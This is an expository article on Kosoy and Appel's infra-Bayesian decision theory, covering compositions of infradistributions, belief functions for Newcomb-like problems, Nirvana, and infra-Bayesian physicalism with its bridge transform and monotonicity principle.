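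If everything is sharp, Murphy picks an allowed x and then an allowed y for that x. The allowed pairs form a compact set, so the joint belief is sharp. This case takes Kosoy and Appel more work to prove than the others, because proving compactness requires showing that the set of allowed y varies continuously with x.

When two infradistributions of different types are composed, the result can belong to neither type. For example, a first-stage a-measure with λ = 3 and b = 0, followed by λₓ = ½ and bₓ = ½ for every x, gives a mass of 1.5 and a guaranteed utility of 1.5.

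If the agent cares only about y, it can push the joint belief forward to Y, which gives f the value h(v) with v(x) = K(x)(f). Mixing is a special case, where x is the hypothesis and h is the prior. Union is another, where h is a sharp belief that allows the hypotheses in some set, and Murphy picks whichever gives f the lowest value. A credal prior lies between these two extremes.

Pushing a sharp belief through an ordinary probabilistic kernel, which assigns a single probability distribution to each input, can produce a belief that is not sharp. Suppose someone flips one of two coins, which land heads with probability ¼ and ¾, and the agent has no idea which. The belief about which coin was flipped is sharp. The resulting belief about the flip allows any probability of heads from ¼ to ¾, so it is crisp but not sharp. This doesn't contradict the result for semidirect products, because the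 distribution for a biased coin is not sharp.

### When the order matters

The direct product h₁ × h₂ is the semidirect product in which K(x) is h₂ for every x. The order of the factors matters for infradistributions, but not for ordinary probability distributions, where the product is the usual joint distribution of independent variables.

Suppose a bet pays 1 if a fair coin matches a bit about which the agent is completely ignorant, counting heads as 1. If Murphy picks the bit before the coin is flipped, the coin matches it with probability ½ either way, so the bet is worth ½. If the coin is flipped first, Murphy can pick the bit that doesn't match, so the bet is worth 0. Both components are crisp, so this dependence on order doesn't come from unusual masses or guaranteed utilities.

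Grouping doesn't matter, since (h₁ × h₂) × h₃ equals h₁ × (h₂ × h₃). Only the order in which Murphy learns things does.

Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, treat this dependence on order as a defect of the usual way of composing credal sets. They consider programs that flip fair coins and make Knightian draws. Each Knightian draw is from a new urn whose contents are completely unknown. One program makes a Knightian draw and flips a coin, then returns red if the draw is "true" and otherwise green or blue depending on the coin. A second program uses a separate Knightian draw for each result of the coin flip.

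The first program gives the set of all mixtures of two distributions, one that is certain to be red and one with an even chance of green or blue. The second gives a larger set that also contains an even chance of red or green and an even chance of red or blue. A ticket that pays ½ on red, 1 on green and nothing on blue has a worst-case expected payoff of ½ under the first set and ¼ under the second.

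Liell-Cock and Staton show that two ordinary rules of programming make these programs equal. One rule allows swapping two steps that don't depend on each other. The other allows moving a step that occurs in both branches of an if-statement to before the statement. When the Knightian draw is moved past the coin flip and into the branches, each branch gets its own copy of the draw, and the two copies no longer have to come from the same urn. Liell-Cock and Staton solve this by naming each Knightian draw. Two draws with the same name always agree, so the programs stay distinct and both rules hold. Composing programs this way gives credal sets that are never larger than those from the usual method, and can be smaller.

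The names record whether Murphy makes one choice or several, which an infradistribution over outcomes leaves out. In Kosoy and Appel's framework, the modeller has to supply this information by choosing the order of the stages. The urn should come first if its contents are fixed before anyone flips the coin, and the coin should come first if an opponent sees it and then acts.

Kosoy and Appel also define the free product, which doesn't depend on order. It pulls both beliefs back to the space of pairs and intersects the results. The free product of two fair coins is the set of all joint distributions under which each coin is fair, whether or not the coins are independent, including the one where they always match. Like other intersections, the free product may not exist. It always exists if each belief is homogeneous or 1-Lipschitz, because each set then contains an ordinary probability distribution,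 and the product of the two distributions belongs to both pullbacks.

The coin and the unknown bit also show that some joint beliefs can't be split into stages in a given order. Under the joint belief in which the bit comes first, a bet on "heads and 1" is worth 0, and so is a bet on "tails and 0". If this belief could be split with the coin as the first stage, a bet on 1 after heads would have to be worth 0, and so would a bet on 0 after tails. A bet on a match (heads with 1, or tails with 0) would then also be worth 0, but it is worth ½. By contrast, any ordinary joint distribution over such pairs can be split in either order.

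If a joint belief does have the form h ⋉ K, it still has this form after an update. Kosoy and Appel call this the infra-disintegration theorem. Each K(x) is updated on its own part of the evidence, with its own part of g. Let α(x) be the denominator of that update and β(x) the value that K(x) gives to the discarded part. The new belief about x is

h′(f) = [h(αf + β) − h(β)] / [h(α + β) − h(β)].

The posterior for a credal prior is the case where x is the hypothesis.

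### Recovering the first stage

With infradistributions, unlike ordinary probabilities, adding a second event to a model can change beliefs about the first. Suppose a bet's payoff f(x) depends only on x. Once x is fixed, the payoff is constant in y, so v(x) is the value K(x) gives to that constant. The joint belief therefore gives the bet its original value h(f) if every K(x) is C-additive, meaning that K(x)(c) = c for every constant c. Taking h to be certainty of some x shows that this condition is also necessary for the result to hold for every first-stage belief.

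Suppose the first stage is a fair coin and the second stage, whatever the coin shows, is the belief min(2f(0), ½f(1) + ½), which belongs to none of the named types. A ticket that pays ½ on heads is worth ¼ before the agent considers the second stage. Under the second-stage belief, a constant payoff of ½ is worth ¾, so the ticket is worth 3/8 under the joint belief. Adding the second stage therefore raises the ticket's value to the agent, even though the second stage has no effect on what the ticket pays.

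If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, λ ≤ 1 is already enough to prevent this. A belief with λ ≤ 1 is 1-Lipschitz, so the value of a constant payoff c differs from the value of 0 by at most c, and from the value of 1 by at most 1 − c. Since 0 and 1 keep their values by normalisation,

K(x)(c) ≤ 0 + c = c and K(x)(c) ≥ 1 − (1 − c) = c.

The value is therefore exactly c. When c is above 1, only the first inequality still applies. For example, the cohomogeneous belief min(f(1), ½f(0) + ½) assigns a value of 2 to a constant payoff of 3. So with unrestricted payoffs, a cohomogeneous second stage can lower the value of a bet on the first stage.

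Homogeneous kernels also pass this test for payoffs between 0 and 1, because K(x)(c) = c·K(x)(1) = c. They can fail it for negative payoffs, as min(3f(0), f(1)) does.

### Infinitely many stages

Some models, such as a Markov decision process that runs forever, have no last stage. To value a payoff that depends on the whole sequence, Kosoy and Appel cut the sequence off after n stages and assume the worst about the rest, within a compact set chosen for each later stage. They value the resulting payoff with the n-stage product and let n grow. If every kernel is C-additive, the values converge to a limit that doesn't depend on the choice of compact sets. Projecting the infinite product onto the first n stages then recovers the n-stage product.

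Without C-additivity, small distortions at each stage can add up to large ones. If every stage uses the homogeneous kernel min(3f(0), f(1)), a payoff of −1 that was settled at the start is worth −3 after one further stage, −9 after two and −27 after three. If every stage uses the cohomogeneous kernel above, a settled payoff of 3 is worth 2, then 1.5, then 1.25, converging to 1, a limit that has little to do with the original payoff. Kosoy and Appel proved that C-additivity is sufficient for an infinite product and left open whether it is necessary.

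The requirement narrows the choice of types because a C-additive kernel that is also homogeneous or cohomogeneous is crisp. With unrestricted payoffs, the theorem therefore covers only kernels that are C-additive, crisp or sharp.

For payoffs between 0 and 1, *proofs theorem 4* replaces that condition with a weaker one, that every kernel satisfies K(x)(c) ≥ c, with equality at c = 1. By the second inequality above, any 1-Lipschitz kernel that gives 1 the value 1 meets this condition, even if it gives 0 a value above 0. In the proof outline in *proofs theorem 1*, the condition ensures that if a payoff depends only on the first few stages, adding more stages can't lower its value. Since the value also can't exceed 1, it converges.

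The condition K(x)(c) ≥ c, with equality at 1, doesn't by itself guarantee that an infinite composition is an infradistribution. The kernel min(2f(0), ½f(1) + ½) satisfies it. If every stage uses this kernel, the value of a settled payoff of ½ rises to ¾, then 7/8, and tends to 1. The same limit holds for every other positive constant, but a payoff of 0 keeps the value 0. The limit therefore jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the payoff is positive, so it isn't Lipschitz and can't be an infradistribution. The masses must also stay bounded, which λ ≤ 1 ensures.

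### Types and operations

In the table, "yes" means that the result has the type whenever all the input beliefs have it. A type in brackets is what the result is guaranteed to be instead. The pushforward is along a continuous function. The entries apply only when the operation produces an infradistribution. This requires a nonzero denominator for updating, a finite average Lipschitz constant for infinite mixtures, and normalisation for intersections.

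| Type | Update, g = 0 | Update, g = 1 | Update, general g | Mixing | Union | Intersection | Pushforward | Pullback | Semidirect product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| homogeneous | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| cohomogeneous | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| C-additive | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 1-Lipschitz | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
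| crisp | no (homogeneous) | no (cohomogeneous) | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| sharp | no (homogeneous) | no (cohomogeneous) | no | no (crisp) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| general | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

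## Why did decision theory need more than sets of probabilities?

When an agent bets on an urn, its choice affects what it wins but not which ball comes out. In some decision problems, the environment does depend on the choice, because part of it responds to a prediction of what the agent will do. An environment that can simulate the agent's later choices can make the agent's situation better or worse before it makes them. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, an AI safety podcast, Kosoy presented such problems as one motive for infra-Bayesianism.

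The standard example is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take either an opaque box or that box plus a small visible sum. A predictor called Omega has put a large sum in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would leave the visible sum. Agents that leave the visible sum tend to end up richer.

In harder cases, Omega predicts what the agent would do in a situation that never arises. The environment then depends on the agent's whole policy, which gives an action for every possible history of actions and observations. Updateless decision theory (UDT) deals with these cases by choosing the policy that looks best before any observation and following it throughout. Kosoy and Appel wanted an agent that makes the same choices while still updating its beliefs.

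### A belief for each policy

Kosoy and Appel solve this problem in *Belief functions and decision theory* (2020) by giving the agent a separate belief for each policy. A belief function Θ maps each policy π to a set of a-measures over histories. These sets are inframeasures, which resemble infradistributions but need not be normalised. The agent chooses the policy π with the highest worst-case value Θ(π)(U), where U is its utility function.

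Counterfactual mugging shows why normalisation is a problem. Omega flips a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Suppose the agent starts with $100 and Omega's predictions are always correct.

| Policy | Final wealth on heads | Final wealth on tails | Expected wealth |
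|---|---|---|---|
| pay | $10,100 | $0 | $5,050 |
| refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Before the coin lands, one ordinary probability distribution per policy is enough, and the agent plans to pay. If it simply conditions on tails, it faces a choice between $0 and $100 and refuses to pay.

When the agent sees tails, the infra-Bayesian update keeps the heads branch's contribution to expected utility in the b term. Let a utility of 1 correspond to $10,100. Both policies keep a mass of ½ after tails. If the policy is to pay, heads contributes ½ × 1, so b = 0.5. If it is to refuse, heads contributes ½ × 100/10,100, so b is about 0.005. The off-event utility function is the same in both cases, and b differs because the policy changes what happens on heads.

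Normalising each belief separately would set b to 0 and λ to 1 for both policies, which erases the difference between them:

| After tails | Pay: (λ, b) | Refuse: (λ, b) | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| update without normalising | (0.500, 0.500) | (0.500, 0.005) | 0.500 | 0.010 |
| normalise separately | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.010 |
| normalise jointly | (0.502, 0.498) | (0.502, 0) | 0.498 | 0.005 |

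Kosoy and Appel therefore normalise the belief function as a whole. They apply the same shift and rescaling to every policy, chosen so that, across all policies, the lowest value of the constant payoff 0 is 0 and the highest value of the constant payoff 1 is 1. This preserves the ranking of policies, and with it dynamic consistency.

No common shift and rescaling could turn both beliefs into infradistributions here, because an infradistribution gives the constant payoff 0 the value 0 and the two b terms differ. In the last row, for example, the belief for refusing gives the constant payoff 1 a value of only 0.502. Joint normalisation also has the drawback that a mixture of normalised belief functions may need normalising again, unlike a mixture of infradistributions.

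In 2021, Appel changed half of the condition to require that the *lowest* value any policy gives to 1 be 1. The union of the beliefs for all policies is then an infradistribution. It describes the world from outside, with complete uncertainty about which policy the agent will follow.

Belief functions can represent a wide range of problems. Suppose the agent considers a set of environments that depend on its policy. Kosoy and Appel prove that the optimal policies for the corresponding belief function are exactly those with the highest worst-case expected utility over that set. If the set contains only one environment, the agent makes the same choices as a UDT agent.

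### How Nirvana works

A belief function lists the consequences of complete policies. An ordinary environment instead receives one action at a time and returns an observation, which is the form that reinforcement learning normally assumes. Nirvana, the artificial best outcome, makes it possible to convert many belief functions into sets of ordinary environments:

1. Make a copy of the environment for each policy, and fix Omega's prediction in that copy to the policy. Counterfactual mugging gives two copies, one in which Omega expects payment and one in which it expects refusal.
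2. Add Nirvana to both copies. If the agent ever acts against the fixed prediction, it goes to Nirvana.
3. Let Murphy choose the copy.
4. Choose the policy with the best worst case.

Each copy reacts only to the agent's actions, since its prediction is fixed. If Nirvana is worth N, the expected utilities are as follows:

| Agent's policy | Omega expects payment | Omega expects refusal |
|---|---|---|
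| pay | 0.5 | 0.005 + N/2 |
| refuse | 0.5 + N/2 | 0.010 |

Suppose N is infinite. If the agent's policy is to pay, Murphy can't choose the copy that expects refusal, because half the time the coin would land tails and the agent would prove the prediction wrong. He therefore chooses the copy that expects payment. If the policy is to refuse, he chooses the copy that expects refusal. Murphy's choice matches the policy, as Omega's prediction would, so paying is worth 0.5 and refusing 0.010, the same as under a perfect predictor, and the agent pays.

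The agent never reaches Nirvana. Kosoy and Appel require that, against every policy, Murphy has at least one option without Nirvana. Otherwise the agent would ignore everything else to pursue an infinite reward it will not receive.

### Infinite reward or a reward of 1

Nirvana can also be worth 1, the same as the best ordinary outcome. In counterfactual mugging, a false prediction of refusal then costs the paying agent $10,000 on heads and gains it $10,100 on tails, where it enters Nirvana instead of ending up with nothing. On average, the agent is only $50 better off when Omega is wrong, but that is enough for Murphy to choose the correct prediction.

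If the coin landed tails with probability only 0.4, Murphy would choose the false prediction. The value of paying would fall from 0.6 to about 0.41. The agent would still prefer paying to refusing, but it would wrongly take a sure payoff of 0.5 instead of playing the game.

Giving Nirvana a reward of 1 has the advantage of fitting it into the ordinary theory, since a credal set that includes Nirvana amounts to a cohomogeneous belief about the ordinary histories. For example, if the agent pays but Omega expects refusal, removing Nirvana from the model leaves an a-measure with λ = ½ and b = ½.

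If Nirvana is infinitely good, Murphy never chooses a distribution that gives it any probability. Deleting all such distributions leaves a crisp belief about ordinary histories.

The 2020 version of the theory used infinite reward because infinite reward can represent more problems, but this required special rules. For example, an update that discards a branch containing Nirvana would add infinite utility to b, so the update rule first removes any a-measure that puts Nirvana in that branch.

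Appel's 2021 version derives Nirvana from updating. It starts with a model that describes the world from outside and includes the agent's actions among the events. To evaluate an action, the agent updates on taking it, with an off-event utility of 1. This is equivalent to replacing every outcome that conflicts with the action with a contradictory belief, the single a-measure with λ = 0 and b = 1. That belief values every payoff at 1, as guaranteed Nirvana does. It isn't an infradistribution, because it values even the payoff 0 at 1. When payoffs have no upper limit, the contradictory belief is the empty set, which gives every payoff infinite value.

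### Acting against a prediction about oneself

Updating on an action in this way can make the action look good merely because the model assigns it a low probability. When the agent considers taking such an action, most of the probability turns into guaranteed utility.

Appel illustrates this with the cosmic ray problem. Going left is worth 0.4 and going right is worth 0.5, but a cosmic ray may flip the agent's decision and leave it with 0. If the agent is almost certain that it will go left, going right would be strong evidence of a cosmic ray. An agent that follows evidential decision theory judges each action by its expected payoff conditional on taking it, so it goes left and confirms its own expectation.

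With an off-event utility of 1, the infra-Bayesian agent's choice depends on how the model represents its freedom to choose:

| Model | Value of left | Value of right |
|---|---|---|
| one distribution: left with probability 0.999, right because of a cosmic ray with probability 0.001 | 0.4006 | 0.999 |
| two distributions: certainly left, or certainly right because of a cosmic ray | 0.4 | 0 |
| two distributions: the agent intends left or intends right, and a cosmic ray flips either intention with probability 0.001 | 0.4006 | 0.5005 |

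Under the first model, the agent goes right only because the model gives that choice a probability near zero. By the same reasoning, it might take a disastrous action that is improbable under the model. The other two models avoid this by leaving Knightian uncertainty about the choice itself. For each action, they contain a distribution that makes it likely, and Murphy uses that distribution to evaluate the action. The agent goes left under the second model, where choosing right brings on the cosmic ray, and right under the third, where cosmic rays are rare whatever it chooses.

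A set of probability distributions is therefore useful even when the agent knows everything about the world except its own action. In the third model, the reward for Nirvana must be finite, because both distributions give each action a probability below 1. An infinite reward would make both actions infinitely good and leave the agent with no basis for choosing between them. With a reward of 1, the agent can weigh the benefit of defying a prediction against the action's ordinary consequences.

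### Predictions that the agent can't refute

The construction fails if a false prediction keeps the agent out of the situation where it could prove the prediction wrong. This happens in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. Omega puts $100 in the first box if it predicts that the agent would take only that box if it saw the box was full. The second box always contains $1.

The best policy is to take only the first box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. This policy earns $100 if Omega predicts perfectly. But Murphy can choose the copy of the environment in which Omega expects the agent to take both boxes whatever it sees. The first box is then empty, so the agent takes both boxes and gets $1. Because it never sees a full box, it never contradicts the prediction. Always taking both boxes also has a worst case of $1, so the agent has no reason to prefer the better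 policy.

Kosoy and Appel call a belief function pseudocausal if it rules out such cases, meaning that what happens can't depend on how the agent would act in situations that have probability zero. Formally, if the belief for a policy π contains an a-measure that gives positive measure only to histories that another policy π′ could also have produced, then the belief for π′ must contain the same a-measure. Belief functions that need not meet this condition are called acausal.

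According to *belief functions and decision theory*, Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging are pseudocausal, as are XOR blackmail and Death in Damascus. In XOR blackmail, an accurate predictor sends a demand for money only if either a certain disaster has happened or the agent will pay on receiving the demand, but not both. In Death in Damascus, Death predicts which city the agent will flee to and waits there.

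Perfect prediction causes no problems when the agent makes a bad situation worse to prevent it from arising, as when it refuses to pay the blackmailer. Problems arise when the agent must make a good situation worse to bring it about, as when it leaves $1 behind to make a full box possible. Another example is Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if the driver predicts that the traveller will pay once safely in town, and a traveller left in the desert can't prove that prediction wrong.

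A small error rate makes the transparent version pseudocausal. Suppose Omega fills the wrong way 1% of the time and Nirvana is worth N dollars. The best policy earns an average of $99.01 if Omega has predicted it correctly. If Omega wrongly expects the agent to take both boxes, the policy earns

0.99 × $1 + 0.01 × $N.

An infinite N makes this infinite, so Murphy chooses the correct prediction. With a finite N, Murphy does so only if N is at least 9,802. If Nirvana is worth $101, the most the agent could win, the best policy is worth only $2.00, the same as always taking both boxes.

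Appel's 2021 work gives a general condition for finite rewards. It applies when the belief for each policy is crisp, Nirvana is worth 1 and ordinary payoffs lie between 0 and some x ≤ 1. Take any distribution μ in the belief for π, and suppose the agent actually follows π′. Then the requirement is

(probability under μ of a history that π′ rules out) ≥ x × (distance from μ to the belief for π′).

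The distance is measured to the nearest distribution in the belief for π′, using total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The left-hand side is the agent's chance of proving a wrong prediction false, and the distance measures how much the wrong prediction changes what happens. If the condition holds, Murphy gains nothing by letting Omega mispredict.

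In counterfactual mugging, the left-hand side is ½ and the distance is 1, because the two policies never lead to the same history. The condition therefore holds for x = ½, so making Nirvana twice as good as the best ordinary outcome is enough for any utility function. A reward of 1 sufficed for the dollar payoffs above because paying on tails is a bad outcome. In the transparent problem with a 1% error rate, the condition requires Nirvana to be 99 times as good as the best ordinary outcome.

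For a perfect predictor, neither a finite reward nor an ordinary infinite one is enough. Kosoy and Appel extend measures so that an outcome can count as possible even if its probability is zero, as though it had an infinitesimal probability. Murphy then avoids any environment in which Nirvana is possible. The extension lets Kosoy and Appel translate every acausal belief function into a set of environments. The alternative is to leave Nirvana out and work with the acausal belief function directly, which handles the perfect predictor without difficulty.

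### What the translation theorems require

Appel's 2021 theorems connect belief functions to models that evolve step by step. Reinforcement learning often uses partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs, in which each action changes a hidden state and produces an observation according to fixed probabilities. An infra-POMDP replaces these probabilities with inframeasures.

If the transitions of an infra-POMDP meet certain conditions, running it forward always gives a pseudocausal belief function, apart from normalisation. Two of the conditions concern the type of the transitions:

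- They must be 1-Lipschitz, so λ can't exceed 1.
- They must not lower the value of any constant payoff, so K(x)(c) ≥ c.

The two conditions on type come from the requirements for composing infinitely many stages. The remaining conditions are technical and concern continuity and compact almost-support. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, crisp and cohomogeneous transitions satisfy both conditions on type, and so does the contradictory belief with λ = 0 and b = 1.

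If the transitions are also crisp, the belief function is causal, meaning it comes from a set of environments that respond only to the agent's actions. Crisp transitions alone therefore can't represent counterfactual mugging. They can once the model includes Nirvana, because there is a theorem that gives a way to construct such a model for any pseudocausal belief function.

In that model, the hidden state is a "destiny", a complete history of everything the agent will do and observe. If the agent's action matches its destiny, the agent receives the next observation. If it doesn't match, the original pseudocausal model gives the contradictory belief. Appel replaces that belief with an ordinary state called Nirvana, which has utility 1 and which the agent never leaves. This makes the transitions crisp and leaves every policy's worst-case value unchanged.

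Murphy chooses the destiny at the start from the union of the beliefs for all policies. If each policy's belief is crisp, this union is too, so the whole model uses only credal sets. Such models can express every pseudocausal problem in which the belief for each policy starts out crisp, including Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging. The masses and guaranteed utilities return if one removes Nirvana, or if the agent updates on its observations.

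The theorems also place conditions on the belief function. Its beliefs must share an upper bound on λ. Across all policies, the lowest value of a constant payoff of 0 must be 0, and the lowest value of a constant payoff of 1 must be 1. If payoffs have no upper limit, the value of an infinite payoff must also be the same under every policy. Appel found this last condition in the mathematics but could not say what it means.

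A continuity condition excludes some predictors. Suppose the agent faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly. The condition allows Omega to fill the box only if it predicts that the agent will leave the small sum behind for the next 100 rounds, but doesn't allow Omega to require this for all future rounds, because a single change in the agent's policy a million rounds later would then affect what happens now. Kosoy and Appel use this condition to prove that an optimal policy exists.

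Belief functions also assume that the agent remembers its whole history. This excludes the absent-minded driver problem, in which a driver must choose whether to turn off at an exit without remembering whether he has already passed an identical one. An agent also gets the right answer in any of these problems only if it already has the right belief function. Kosoy and Appel call their analysis "cheating" for this reason, and are more interested in whether an agent with a broad prior can learn such a problem by facing it repeatedly.

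## Why does infra-Bayesian physicalism use cohomogeneous beliefs?

A belief function describes an agent that is separate from its environment, sending out actions and receiving observations. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021), Kosoy and Appel remove this boundary and give the agent no privileged place in the physics. Their physicalist agent has joint beliefs about the physical world and about the outputs of programs, including the program that makes its own decisions. It uses these beliefs to infer which programs the physical world is running.

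Physics describes particles and fields rather than the pixels of a camera. An agent that predicts its own observations therefore needs extra rules to locate its camera in the world, and these rules make every hypothesis longer. They also make it easy to state strange hypotheses, such as "physics changes once all the pixels are black". This is only slightly longer than ordinary physics, so an agent that favours short hypotheses must give significant weight to the possibility that covering its camera with a towel would change the laws of nature.

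Cohomogeneous beliefs suit infra-Bayesian physicalism because several of its steps delete part of a measure, and what remains must still count as a possible belief.

### Losses instead of payoffs

The theory's basic object is the homogeneous ultracontribution, a closed convex set Θ of measures with mass at most 1, with all smaller measures included. It gives a function ℓ the highest value that any of these measures gives:

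Θ(ℓ) = max of θ(ℓ) over all θ in Θ.

Kosoy and Appel apply the rule to losses, so the highest value is again the worst case. Taking the highest value would be optimistic if ℓ were a payoff.

Suppose payoffs are at most 1, and let the loss be the shortfall from 1, so ℓ = 1 − f. Write |θ| for the mass of θ. The worst-case payoff is then

h(f) = 1 − max θ(1 − f) = min [θ(f) + 1 − |θ|].

The expression in brackets is the value of f under an a-measure with λ = |θ| and b = 1 − |θ|. So every measure θ becomes a point with λ + b = 1, which is the condition for a cohomogeneous belief. For example, if θ has mass 0.7 and f is 0.5 everywhere, the expected loss is 0.35, and adding b = 0.3 gives a value of 0.65.

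"Homogeneous" becomes "cohomogeneous" because a loss of 0 is a payoff of 1, so scaling every loss means scaling every payoff's distance from 1.

Missing mass adds nothing to the expected loss, so the agent treats it as a chance of the best possible outcome. If the largest mass in Θ is M < 1, then h(0) = 1 − M, so the belief isn't normalised and isn't an infradistribution. Kosoy and Appel call a set an "ultradistribution" if it contains at least one probability distribution. The set that contains only the zero measure gives every loss the value 0, so it is the contradictory belief that stands for Nirvana.

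If payoffs can exceed 1, some losses are negative. The zero measure belongs to every ultracontribution and always gives an expected loss of 0, so the worst-case loss can't be negative and no payoff function can have a value above 1. Adding the smaller measures to a set is therefore harmless only if payoffs can't exceed 1.

### Which programs are running?

Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and the agent assigns no probabilities to the two outputs. A lamp is lit with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.4 if it is 0. The hypothesis Θ contains every joint distribution over the output and the lamp's state that fits this description, along with all smaller measures.

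Kosoy and Appel's bridge transform adds a third variable, α, the set of outputs compatible with the physical facts. If α = {0, 1}, either output is possible, so the world isn't running the program. If α = {1}, the world is running it and the output is 1. The actual output always belongs to α.

A candidate measure over output, α and lamp belongs to the transformed belief if it passes a test for every rule that reassigns outputs, such as "set the output to 0" or "swap 0 and 1":

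1. Apply the rule to the output, leaving α and the lamp as they are.
2. Delete the mass wherever the new output is not in α.
3. Ignore α, and check that Θ contains the remaining measure.

Consider a candidate in which the output is always 1:

| α | Lamp | Mass | Mass after setting the output to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 1} | lit | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| {0, 1} | unlit | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| {1} | lit | 0.5 | deleted |

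The remaining measure has mass 0.5. Given an output of 0, Θ has a distribution with 0.4 on lit and 0.6 on unlit. The remaining measure is smaller than this distribution, so Θ contains it. The other rules either give the same remainder or leave the candidate unchanged, so the candidate passes.

Under this candidate, the probability that the program isn't running is ½. No candidate can make that probability higher, because the two lamp distributions overlap by only 0.4 + 0.1 = ½. Kosoy and Appel prove that, for any two-output program, the highest probability that it isn't running is 1 minus the total variation distance between the two physical distributions.

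If Θ were a credal set, the candidate would fail because the remaining measure isn't a probability distribution. Only candidates that lose no mass could pass, which requires α = {0, 1} everywhere. The lamp would then have the same probabilities whichever output the rule sets, but Θ requires 0.4 for one output and 0.9 for the other. No candidate would pass, so the transformed belief would be empty. If the lamp didn't depend on the output, some candidates would pass, but the program would not be running under any of them.

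One could try to keep credal sets by relaxing the third step, but the relaxed rule gives a different result from Kosoy and Appel's transform even for an ordinary probability distribution. Under this rule, a remainder passes if it is smaller than some distribution in the credal set, and the transformed belief includes only candidates with mass 1. The lamp candidate passes.

Suppose the agent gives each output probability ½, and there is no lamp. Let m be the mass on "not running". Setting the output to 0 moves all of m to output 0, where it joins any mass on "running with output 0". This total can't exceed ½, and neither can the corresponding total for output 1. The extremes are m = 0, with mass ½ on each of the two ways of running, and m = ½, with no mass on running. As a-measures, they have (λ, b) = (1, 0) and (½, ½), so the transformed belief is cohomogeneous but not crisp.

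If the loss is 0.2 when the program is running and 1 when it isn't, the worst case is 0.5 under the full transform. It would be 0.2 under the version restricted to mass 1, because the program is running in every measure with mass 1. When a reader asked whether ordinary probability theory would be enough, Kosoy similarly replied that the transform degenerates on Bayesian hypotheses, so that more or less every program is always running. An agent needs Knightian uncertainty about a program's output before it can meaningfully ask whether the universe is running the program.

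### Evaluating a policy

The agent has a prior over many hypotheses, which may describe the physical world in different terms. It transforms each hypothesis, drops the physical state, and then mixes the results, because mixing first can destroy information. Suppose a switch copies the program's output under one hypothesis and shows the opposite under another. Under each hypothesis the switch reveals the output, so the program must be running. In an equal mixture that doesn't record which hypothesis is true, the switch is equally likely to be on or off whatever the output is, so the program need not be running.

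To evaluate a policy, the agent intersects its transformed belief with the set of all measures on outcomes in which its program follows that policy. The program has to match the policy only after histories that could really have happened to the agent, so copies with fake memories don't count. At this step it again matters that measures can have total mass below 1.

Suppose the agent chooses between actions 0 and 1, and has two hypotheses with prior probability ½ each. The first leaves the choice completely open, with a loss of 0.4 for action 0 and 0.6 for action 1. Under the second, the agent certainly chooses action 0, with a loss of 0.4. Every probability distribution in the mixture gives action 0 a probability of at least ½, so none remains when the mixture is intersected with the distributions in which the agent certainly chooses action 1. With credal sets, the agent would therefore have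 no value for action 1. With ultracontributions, the second hypothesis can contribute the zero measure, which leaves a mass of ½ from the first.

The worst-case losses are 0.4 for action 0 and ½ × 0.6 = 0.3 for action 1, so the agent chooses action 1, even though it is worse under the only hypothesis that allows it. This is the same fault as in the cosmic ray problem, where an action looks good because the model makes it improbable. Ultracontributions let the agent compare the two actions, but the comparison is sensible only if its hypotheses leave its own behaviour open. Kosoy gave this as another reason physicalism needs Knightian uncertainty, since under Bayesian hypotheses, most policies the agent could select would produce Nirvana.

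If a set contains every measure smaller than any of its members, removing a member's mass outside an event gives another member of the set. The intersection therefore consists of exactly these trimmed measures. Apart from the final shift and rescaling, taking the intersection is also the same as updating with an off-event utility of 1, which can turn a crisp belief into a cohomogeneous one.

### Theorems and preferences

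Kosoy and Appel prove that the bridge transform always exists on finite spaces, and that ignoring α in the result gives back the original hypothesis. They also check that physicalism agrees with the older theory where it should. Each policy's physicalist loss equals its ordinary loss if the environment responds only to the agent's actions and the agent can't use its computer to simulate itself on other histories.

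The agreement fails for pseudocausal problems such as counterfactual mugging. If Omega simulates the agent in a situation that never arises, a selfish physicalist agent counts the simulation as its own experience and can incur the loss from it. Kosoy and Appel expect non-selfish agents to avoid this problem. They also describe their definition of following a policy as tentative.

None of these theorems shows that physicalism requires cohomogeneous beliefs. The choice between cohomogeneous and crisp beliefs is substantive, as the lamp shows, but Kosoy has said only that physicalism seems to work better with cohomogeneous ones. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls the use of ultradistributions "purely notational" in reference to a separate choice, between maximising losses and minimising payoffs. Appel originally wrote most of the proofs in terms of payoffs.

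### Why more computation is never worse

The most serious objection to the theory is that, because its beliefs include smaller measures, the transformed belief can establish that some programs are running but can never rule out that others are running too. If we shrink α in a candidate that passes the bridge test, so that the physical world determines more about the program's output, the test deletes at least as much mass as before. The remainder is no larger, so Θ still contains it and the candidate still passes.

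Kosoy and Appel want this asymmetry because a more detailed description of the world may include computations that are absent from a coarser one. For example, a description in terms of atoms can contain computations that don't appear in a description of the same world in terms of large objects.

The asymmetry limits what the agent can care about. Suppose a program causes a loss of 0.8 if it runs and 0.3 if it doesn't. Wherever the program might not be running, Murphy can choose a measure under which it is, so the agent acts as if the loss were 0.8 in both cases and has no reason to stop the program. In general, the agent behaves as if running more computations never increases its loss, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle.

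Suppose an agent without memory cares only about seeing a red room or a green room. The principle requires the agent to rank seeing neither room as worst and having copies in both rooms as best. For selfish agents, death is therefore the worst outcome and additional copies are never harmful. People, however, can easily imagine lives and worlds that they consider worse than nothing.

Kosoy and Appel suggest several ways to deal with the conflict:

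- People may not be perfect physicalists, so the theory needn't describe their preferences.
- The formalism may be wrong.
- An agent can never be certain that death is the end, so it may rank death above the worst case.
- The principle may be correct despite its consequences.

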